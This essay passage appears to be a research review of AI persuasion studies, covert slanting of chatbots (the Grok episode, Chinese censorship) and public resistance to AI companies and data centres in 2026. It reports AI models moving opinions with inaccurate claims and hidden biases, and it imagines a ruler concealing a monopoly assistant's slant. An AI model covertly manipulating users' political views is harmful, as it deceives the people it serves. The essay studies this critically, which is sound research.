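Surveillance can also damage a society long after it ends. By the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one informer for every hundred people, but it recruited more heavily in some districts than in others. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on opposite sides of district borders. They found that after reunification, people in counties with more informers trusted strangers and institutions less, and earned less.

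The Stasi's spying does not seem to have made East Germans especially hostile to facial recognition. In the four-country survey, 40 percent of them accepted it, compared with 37 percent of West Germans. The sample included only 172 East Germans, for a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference means little. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, suggests why people might react differently to digital surveillance than to informers. In an experiment with Chinese students, digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than in-person surveillance did, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human intruder. Cameras don't give people a reason to suspect that a colleague or cousin is informing on them. AI may therefore let a state watch people more closely than the Stasi did while provoking less resentment.

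### Telling approval from fear

The best evidence of approval is the strong support in Kostka's first survey and the fairly high ratings that students gave social credit even after learning about its political use. Unrest fell where police had facial recognition, which points to fear or arrests. The belief that the intelligence services can read everything anyway suggests resignation. But these findings come from different people and systems, so they cannot show how much each motive contributes in any one place.

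A city that planned to install cameras in stages could find out by drawing lots to decide which districts got them first. A year later, researchers would ask residents for their views both directly and through a list experiment, after telling a random half of them everything the police were allowed to do with the footage. Each district would then vote by secret ballot on whether to keep its cameras. Each motive should produce a different pattern:

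| Why people go along | Direct answers and list experiment | After learning the uses | In the secret ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Both show high support | Support holds | Keep the cameras |
| Ignorance | Both show high support | Support falls | Keep them, unless voters have learned the uses |
| Fear | Direct answers show more support | Direct answers hardly change | Remove them |
| Resignation | Both show low support | Little changes | Remove them, if voters believe the result will count |

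Suppose 80 percent of residents express support when asked directly, whether or not their district has cameras, but the list experiment puts support at 75 percent in districts without cameras and 55 percent in districts with them. The cameras would then have made about 20 percent of people hide their opposition. If each list estimate has a margin of error of nine points, the margin for the difference between them is about 13 points, so a 20-point effect would be detectable.

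China's government is unlikely to hold such a ballot. A simpler test would be to open a staffed gate next to the facial-recognition gate at a railway station, with equally short queues, and count how many passengers used the staffed one. If the three-quarters of Chinese people who said they wanted a traditional option meant it, many should use it. If few did, they might prefer the camera, or they might be afraid to be seen avoiding it.

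## Can AI persuade a public to accept concentrated power?

Unlike surveillance, which can discourage people from protesting, a chatbot can give them reasons to think that a leader deserves more power, and it can do so in millions of private conversations at once. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change political opinions, but almost always opinions about ordinary policies or candidates.

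### How far a conversation moves people

The first experiments used single messages. Messages written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, raised American voters' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4 percent, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues). Conversations persuade more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that the researchers had instructed to argue one side, and rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group did.

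The models were most persuasive when they used a lot of facts. Those told to present facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is surprising given how much people have worried about it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

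About 30 percent of the claims in the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, attributed the inaccuracies to models running out of good facts when they have to keep producing more.

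Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. Before the 2024 US election, Hause Lin, Rand and others had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*, puts the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Lin's team repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, and opposition voters moved by about 10 points (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, which may explain the smaller effect in the US.

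More people warmed to the other candidate than changed how they planned to vote. Rand said that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, said afterwards that they planned to vote differently (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

### Debaters, canvassers and petitions

These effects would matter less if a good human campaigner could match them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Randomly chosen crowd workers could win £10, and the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

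| Human persuaders | Moved people by | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers chosen at random | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best of 1,154 crowd workers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying their past conversations. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

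The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. More of the effect lasted over shorter periods, with about a third remaining in the American election study after a month and around 40 percent in the large British one.

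AI persuasion seems to be improving. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots in early 2025 were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Newer models did better that August. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of Americans who would let illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Companies have since released stronger models.

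Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act, though. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The increase was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause. A leader might therefore gain more by using AI to get supporters to the polls than by trying to convert opponents. The leader might also use it to talk opponents out of signing or marching, but these experiments did not test that.

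### When people do not know about the slant

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out. A government or company could instead slant an assistant that people use for other things.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Maurice Jakesch et al., 2023) tested whether an AI writing assistant can influence its users' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what these people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and most of them did not notice the slant.

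Jillian Fisher and her co-authors used more openly political tasks in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). About 300 Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics and divided a city's budget between public services, with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. People moved towards the chatbot's slant even when it contradicted their own party's views. Science News reports that those who knew more about how AI works were less affected, but that the link was weak.

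A model's slant can also shift voters' preferences when nobody intends it to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and her co-authors had 935 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with ordinary AI models that had no instructions to persuade. The models leaned towards Biden, and his lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points.

These studies are smaller than the ones on open persuasion, and they measured opinions right after a single session. Participants probably also had weak opinions about how to divide an imaginary city's budget. But the studies are closer to how a ruler would probably use AI, because someone who asks for help with a letter is not preparing to resist an argument.

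### Who shapes the answers

Ball and Hackemann describe three ways to slant a model. A company can filter the text a model learns from, which is expensive but keeps knowledge out of the model from the start. It can further train a finished model to prefer some answers. Or it can add hidden instructions to every conversation, which takes little skill and is easy to reverse.

China uses at least the first two. Its internet regulator reportedly makes companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that a model must refuse to answer, about half of which concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek avoid discussing the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and repeat the party's position on Taiwan. Western models also give somewhat censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because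 much of the available text in it has already been censored by China.

In the United States, the Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity and inclusion. For part of May 2025, Elon Musk's Grok raised claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann regard this as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics, while his company blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions. In both accounts, someone changed Grok's answers by editing a few lines of text.

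In 2024, major Western assistants usually gave balanced answers to political questions. But Summerfield and colleagues warned that year that even a weak bias could shift political beliefs if enough people relied on the same model.

### From one conversation to a whole public

Researchers pay participants for their attention, which no campaign can do on a large scale. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary campaigning. They still thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few people choose to discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot.

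Suppose a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points, reaches 20 percent of voters, and half of the effect fades before the election. The average voter's opinion then moves by

10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 point

If the other party has an equally good chatbot that reaches 15 percent of voters, it wins back 0.75 points, which leaves the first party a net gain of 0.25 points. If only a seventh of the effect remains, as in the follow-up to the debating experiments, the first party gains about 0.3 points even when the other party has no chatbot.

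If 80 percent of the public used one assistant and the government allowed no rival, the same effect with the same fading would move the average by 4 points. If people talked to the assistant so often that the effect didn't fade, the average would move by 8 points.

A slant in an everyday assistant would probably persuade less than open argument, but its effect could build up. Suppose each month of use adds 2 points and half of the total fades by the next month. The effect on a regular user, measured after each month's use, then levels off at 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 points, and the average across the public levels off at 3.2.

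| Situation | Effect on each user | Share reached | Share of effect left | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party's chatbot | 10 | 20% | Half | 1 |
| The same, with a rival that reaches 15% | 10 | 20% | Half | 0.25 |
| One assistant, no rival | 10 | 80% | Half | 4 |
| One assistant, no rival, constant use | 10 | 80% | All | 8 |
| A mild slant, renewed monthly, no rival | 4 after build-up | 80% | Already counted | 3.2 |

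Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up in this way. They might have less effect as people get used to the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers should study next.

Gains of this size could decide whether a president can attack the courts and still win. The president in the earlier example would fall to 48 percent of the vote by taking over the courts. If each point of opinion were worth a point of the vote, a party chatbot would raise him to 49 percent, and he would still lose. A monopoly assistant that moved opinion by 4 points would raise him to 52 percent. The conversion from opinion to votes is rough, but the difference between a party chatbot and a monopoly assistant does not depend on it.

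A monopoly would also stop people from hearing the other side. The Nazi takeover of German radio suggests that this can have an effect quickly. The participants who could not tell true claims from false ones could at least have checked them later, but a public with one permitted assistant might have nowhere else to check. People who rely on that assistant for their work would find it hard to give up, even if they noticed the slant.

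Companies, as well as governments, could exert this control. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides in a contest use the same few models, the companies that build them can tilt the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

The strongest reason to expect less persuasion from a monopoly is distrust. People who know that the government controls an assistant may discount what it tells them about the government, and Nazi radio backfired in some places. Chen and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a human or an AI, but telling people that an assistant is an AI is a much milder warning than telling them it belongs to the president. A ruler would therefore have good reason to hide the slant, or to leave the assistant reliable on everything except the few subjects that matter to him.

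### Has anyone tested unchecked power?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI can persuade people to accept a leader without checks. The nearest result is a side finding in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026). When people argued for their own side of a political question in a dialogue with an AI, their support for democratic norms fell by about a third of a standard deviation compared with people who argued for theirs without an AI. The AI was not arguing against democracy, and this part of the analysis was exploratory. Beforehand, 44 percent of the answers were already at the top of the scale, so support had much more room to fall than to rise.

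AI may be less able to persuade people to accept concentrated power than the results for ordinary policies suggest. Most people say they value democracy, and the American election study suggests that firm opinions are harder to change. Bor and Mazepus also found that a party's excuses for weakening democracy barely swayed readers.

However, executive aggrandizement rarely requires people to give up elections outright, and many people know as little about judicial appointments or electoral commissions as about the policies in the British experiments. Unlike a news story, a chatbot can also answer objections. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. A chatbot could help a leader without mentioning checks on his power, by persuading people that he is competent, that the other party is planning to cheat or that protest is useless. The people who control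 chatbots could instead choose to use them to reassure partisans that the other side's voters respect elections.

Companies could train their models to refuse to argue for cancelling an election. In experiments Chen and colleagues ran in August 2025, the chatbots never refused to argue their assigned side, but the only topics were the minimum wage and college tuition. Refusals would not stop a determined government in any case. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by having it draft a dozen replies at each turn and using a second model to pick the most promising one.

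A better experiment would randomly assign voters to four groups. The first would have a neutral conversation. The second would talk to a chatbot that argued for an ordinary policy. The third would talk to a chatbot that argued a president of their own party should be free to ignore the courts. The fourth would hear the same argument as the third and then talk to a second chatbot that defended the courts. Everyone would then choose between invented candidates, some of whom wanted to ignore court rulings, and could sign a real petition for judicial independence. The researchers would repeat the questions after one month and six months.

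If the third group moved as far as the second, it would be no harder to persuade people to give up checks on power than to change their minds on an ordinary issue. The fourth group would show how much protection a rival provides. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in the share who vote for the undemocratic candidate would require about 4,400 people per group, which is feasible given that the large British study had almost 77,000. Such questions are also easy to add to a chatbot study. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), for instance, included questions about anti-democratic attitudes after its conversations.

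The researchers could imitate a monopoly by giving another group a free assistant for everyday use over several months, with a hidden slant for half the group. They would have to tell participants about the slant afterwards, and could not be sure of undoing its effect. A natural experiment would avoid that problem. When a company changes its assistant's instructions, as happened with Grok, researchers could compare how opinions change among its regular users and among people who use a different assistant. They would need to start surveying both groups before the change, because a company that slants its model is unlikely to announce the date.

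## Why do people accept company power they distrust?

AI companies have been gaining users while losing goodwill. When NBC News (2026) surveyed 7,105 American adults between 20 August and 1 September, 70 percent were more worried than excited about AI, and 81 percent thought the government regulated it too little. Yet the share who used it frequently had risen from 14 to 23 percent in about a year. In October, AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent held that view. The same month, in a poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent called it good for themselves.

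These figures may describe different people, so they are less contradictory than they look. All the frequent AI users in NBC's poll could belong to the 30 percent who were not mainly worried. In the ABC poll, the share who think AI is bad for society but good for them could be anywhere from 7 to 50 percent. People who use AI regularly also view it much less negatively, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

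Some people must be using it without trust, though. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reports that a majority of Americans use AI at least once a day. In a Bentley University and Gallup poll described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, only 27 percent trusted businesses to use it responsibly. If both figures are right, more than a fifth of Americans use AI every day without trusting businesses with it. (Boudreau's figure for daily use is far above NBC's for frequent use, perhaps because people who read one AI answer a day don't think of that as frequent.)

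Many people also suspect that the companies are after power. In May, 78 percent of respondents told CBS News (2026) that AI companies encourage the use of AI to gain more power for themselves, though 68 percent also thought the companies wanted to make tasks easier. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) found that 52 percent of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, 35 percent had chosen Big Tech and 58 percent big government.

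### Why distrustful customers stay

One explanation is digital resignation, Nora Draper and Joseph Turow's term for what people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American internet users by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58 percent wanted this control but had come to accept that they had little of it. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned, so ignorance is a poor explanation. *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) argues that companies encourage the feeling, for example with privacy policies full of jargon. As long as people think refusing is pointless, a company doesn't have to persuade them that its conduct is good.

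Something similar may be true of AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans expected companies to develop superhuman AI, although nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. But people can resist even when they expect to lose, and none of these surveys measured whether people used AI because refusing seemed useless.

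People who don't feel resigned to losing their privacy may still give it up for a small reward. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker studied the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do to protect it. They used data from a 2014 project that offered undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 each in bitcoin, in which 3,108 students took part. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students free pizza in return. The offer made students much more willing to give real addresses, even students who had said they cared about privacy. Small details of presentation, such as the order of digital wallets on a screen, also affected how much privacy students ended up with.

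This experiment doesn't refute Draper and Turow, because a student resigned to losing privacy would take the pizza too. The students also gave away their friends' privacy more than their own. AI offers people larger rewards, and they disclose more to it. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that many people consult AI about their health and household budgets.

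*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) offers an explanation that doesn't assume people are careless or defeated. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user needed to leave while others stayed | $59 | $47 |
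| Average amount a user would pay for everyone, including the user, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who were worse off because the product existed | 64% | 48% |

Being without TikTok was worth $87 more ($59 + $28) to the average user if everyone else was without it too. Much of the $59 therefore reflects a wish to avoid being left out, although economists would normally take it as a sign that TikTok makes its users better off. A user can be unhappy with the product and still be right to keep it, because leaving alone would make them worse off.

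No published experiment seems to have measured this for chatbots, but the trap is plausible wherever people compete. A translator who gives up AI while her rivals keep it will lose clients, but if they all gave it up, their fees might recover. She could use it every day and vote for a law against it without contradicting herself. The trap is probably weaker at home, since someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the same answer whatever the neighbours do. Many Americans seem to see their country in a position like the translator's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

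### Customers as a political force

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argue that satisfied consumers protect platform companies from regulation, because politicians hesitate to take away something that millions of people use and like. In July 2015, for example, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a plan to limit the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed customers the long waits they could expect under the plan and invited them to complain to the city, which dropped the plan within days.

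This protection can fail, as it did in 2018, when New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars after drivers' falling incomes and several suicides had changed the debate. Culpepper and Thelen expect companies to lose their customers' support when an event leads those customers to think like citizens instead of consumers.

Their argument and the theory of digital resignation predict different attitudes. Loyal customers should oppose regulation that threatens the product, while resigned ones should want regulation but not expect it. Most poll answers about AI look more like resignation. ABC News found that two-thirds of Americans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 80 percent of Democrats, 66 percent of independents and 54 percent of Republicans. The poll began ten days after the companies signed the White House accord, so their promise to regulate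 themselves had evidently not satisfied most people. About half trusted neither party to handle AI.

But people give up nothing by supporting more regulation in a poll. Many of Uber's customers would have agreed in 2015 that the city should regulate taxis properly, and they still complained when they saw the waiting times. Companies might find more defenders if a law removed a chatbot people relied on, or made it slower and more expensive.

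### The resistance of 2026

The most determined opposition has been to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In the ABC poll, 66 percent opposed building more of them in the United States, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community, as did 58 percent of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that local opposition had risen by 12 points, to 61 percent, while views of AI itself stayed stable. People who used AI were no less opposed to data centres than people who did not.

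However, a Milltown Partners survey reported in July by Axios' *New Orleans hits pause on data centers amid AI backlash* (2026) found that 38 percent would support a data centre near their home and 34 percent would oppose one. But nearly half supported a temporary ban on construction and only 16 percent opposed one, so some of the people who would accept a data centre apparently wanted better terms first.

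Politicians responded. New Orleans banned new data centres for a year. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that an advocacy group then found the state was still issuing some, which led Texas to shut down its automatic permit system.

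On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens initiated more than half of the measures it counted, and cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Capital B describes the measures as bans or halts, but many were narrower. Some applied only to facilities above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, and others only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The results also overstate national opposition to data centres, because towns that are content with them are unlikely to hold a vote.

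People can be resigned to company power and still cast these votes, because resignation depends on whether they can see a way to win. Deleting a chatbot changes almost nothing, but a town can stop a building by voting for a limit. A vote can also get people out of a collective trap, because the result binds everyone at once and nobody has to go first.

### What the midterms can show

Democrats did well in the congressional elections held the same day. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that they also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with candidates whose platforms included hard-line positions on data centres. In an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a major factor. *Crypto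 and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries' political groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

Republicans would probably have lost seats anyway. The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* points out that the president's party usually does badly in midterms, and that voters were furious about the cost of living and the war in Iran. In September, only 16 percent of Boudreau's respondents had named AI as a policy priority. Respondents to an exit poll can name several issues, which encourages them to call any issue on the list a major factor.

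Republican voters' behaviour is more informative. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area, yet still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Svolik finds that voters who value democracy also tend to stick with their party when its candidates undermine it. A local ballot measure lets voters restrict a data centre without helping the other party.

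The industry's money may also have bought more influence than the lost races suggest. Leading the Future, a funding network that wants light regulation, backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of them held safe seats and would have won without help, but they may still listen to the network. Public First, which wants stricter rules, had 10 winners out of 17, including legislators who wrote major state AI laws in Colorado and California. But blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. Regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a Leading the Future spokesman noted, so the network's donors can get much of what they want with the support of a minority of senators, even if most of the public disagrees.

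### Are people objecting to a building or to power?

Some opponents object to who gets to decide. In Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, Nancy Antunes, a retiree and Democrat from Massachusetts, says that "decisions are being made for the company, not for the community". Several of the November measures gave residents a direct say in large projects. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes successful Democrats who campaigned against the technology industry and its growing influence.

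Most of the evidence, however, points to more personal concerns. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026), a survey of 1,000 registered voters, found that they worried most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. The most common type of ballot measure capped electricity demand, which reflects worries about household bills and the reliability of the grid. A company could satisfy many of these voters by paying for its own power station, without becoming any less powerful.

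Limits on construction could help the largest companies. The National Law Review tells investors that existing data centres will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A company that already owns enough computing power would have an advantage over a newcomer that cannot build data centres. Supporting regulation does not necessarily mean opposing AI companies, since Public First's backers include Anthropic, which makes some of the leading models.

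The votes of 2026 show that people will resist AI companies when the harm is local and they have a direct way to stop it. They give little evidence about whether people would resist a company's control of the models, because nobody got to vote on that. Researchers could study this by describing hypothetical data centres to residents and varying the owner, the effect on electricity bills and whether the town had a say. If residents objected more to a data centre owned by a dominant AI company than to an identical one owned by a group of hospitals, with the same noise and effect on bills, concentrated power would be part of the reason.

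### How accepting a company differs from accepting a ruler

Unlike an elected leader, a company can become powerful without the public ever voting on it. Its power comes from millions of individual decisions to try a product. People usually have good reasons for these decisions, but they are deciding about their own work or convenience rather than the company's overall power.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organization by leaving or by complaining. Customers can usually leave more easily than citizens can, so accepting a company's power early on is less risky than accepting a dictator's. But Hirschman noticed that easy exit can weaken complaint, because the people who care most leave first. If the customers who worry most about an AI company's power cancel their subscriptions, those who remain are less likely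 to object.

Leaving a supplier also gets harder the longer a customer relies on it. Suppose a small accounting firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI system, and its old methods would work equally well for the same price. In the first month, returning to them would cost $2,000 in lost time. A firm that plans a year ahead would leave if the price rose by more than about $167 a month. Three years later, the employees who knew the old methods have gone, and returning would cost $60,000. The supplier can now raise the price by almost $5,000 a month, or demand access to the clients' records instead. A rival supplier would protect the firm only if switching to it were cheap.

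When the firm consented to the product in the first month, it did not consent to the terms it has to accept in the third year. Its clients may not have consented to anything. People can come to depend on a company they have never dealt with if their bank, hospital or tax office runs on that company's models, and they cannot end that dependence by cancelling a subscription.

In the ABC poll, 62 percent thought there was a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), an online survey of 5,154 adults, found the same distinction between using AI and obeying it. Using AI also seemed to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge, which could make it hard for them to notice when they have become dependent on it.

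Employees may keep their leverage over a company after its customers have lost theirs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given the political network Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. According to NDTV Profit, he dropped the second donation after massive pushback from OpenAI's staff, who were angry that the network had helped defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. OpenAI still needed those employees in 2026, but if its models take over more of its research, it will have less reason to listen to its staff.
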